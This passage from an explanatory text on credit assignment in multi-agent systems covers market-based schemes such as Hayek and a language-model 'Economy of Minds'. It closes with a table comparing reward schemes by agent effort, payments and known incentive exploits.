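A credit scheme can also fail by losing money. Hayek charges a tiny tax on computation, and when too much money left the system, the economy collapsed, leaving essentially random agents. Kwee and colleagues found a later version of Hayek hard to reproduce. Their version typically got stuck at stacks of five blocks, and they described keeping the system stable as an art.

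*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt the market with language models. The agents share one frozen model and differ in their prompts. Agents that go bankrupt disappear, and successful ones produce variations of themselves. On competition mathematics, a population of agents limited to short outputs started at 15.9% correct. After training, it averaged 43.9% and reached 57.0% in its best run. The same model working alone without those limits scores 51.9%, which the market beat only in its best run. Raising the rent agents pay or changing the size of the rewards lowered the average to between 39.0% and 41.8%.

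Conservation often weakens incentives, as with the equal split and Shapley credit when efforts are complements. A market can do better if buyers compete. Suppose a better plan adds 10 to the value of the program. Two equally good coders would bid the price of the plan up by 10, so the planner would receive the full benefit. A lone coder could keep bidding the old price and take the 10 for itself. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (2025) describes a version of the market in which the winner pays the second-highest bid, and a proof that its Nash equilibrium gives the best possible policy.

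Economy of Minds fixes each agent's bid when the agent enters the population. A planner that improves its plan therefore earns more only if the new plan attracts a higher-bidding agent. Prices can rise over time because new agents bid slightly more than their existing competitors, but the planner may get no immediate reward for a better plan.

Agents can also take credit from each other even when a scheme conserves the total. Shapley credit always sums to the team's value, but an agent can still gain by splitting itself into several agents or hoarding work. Reward exchange also conserves the total, but when two agents each keep half of their own reward and give the other half to their partner, an agent that overstates its cost by 10 gains 5 at its partner's expense.

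### Comparing the schemes

The table compares the schemes for two agents with b = 0.5, where efficient effort is 12 each and produces a team value of 216:

| Scheme | Effort, each agent | Information needed | Total payment | Known exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 4 | Team value | V | Extra identities |
| Shapley credit | 8 | Value of every smaller team | V | Splitting or copying oneself; hoarding work; weakening teammates |
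| Team reward | 12 | Team value | 2V, or 432 | Collusion; extra identities |
| Difference reward | 12 | Team value with each agent at its default | 288 | Collusion; splitting into necessary parts; weakening teammates |
| Reward exchange, s = 0.5 | 12 | Team value and private costs | V | Overstating costs; extra identities |
| Group bonus | 12 or 0, among others | Team value | 200 if the team meets the target | Payer gains from failure; extra identities |
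| Ranking, winner gets 5/6 | 12 | Team value and a ranking | V | Sabotage if the prize is too large |
| Fixed payroll | 6 | Each agent's difference reward | 72, whatever the result | Collusion to do nothing; sabotage |
| Market for the right to act | Depends on competition | Bids and the final reward | The final reward | Theft if property rights are weak; low bids from a lone buyer |
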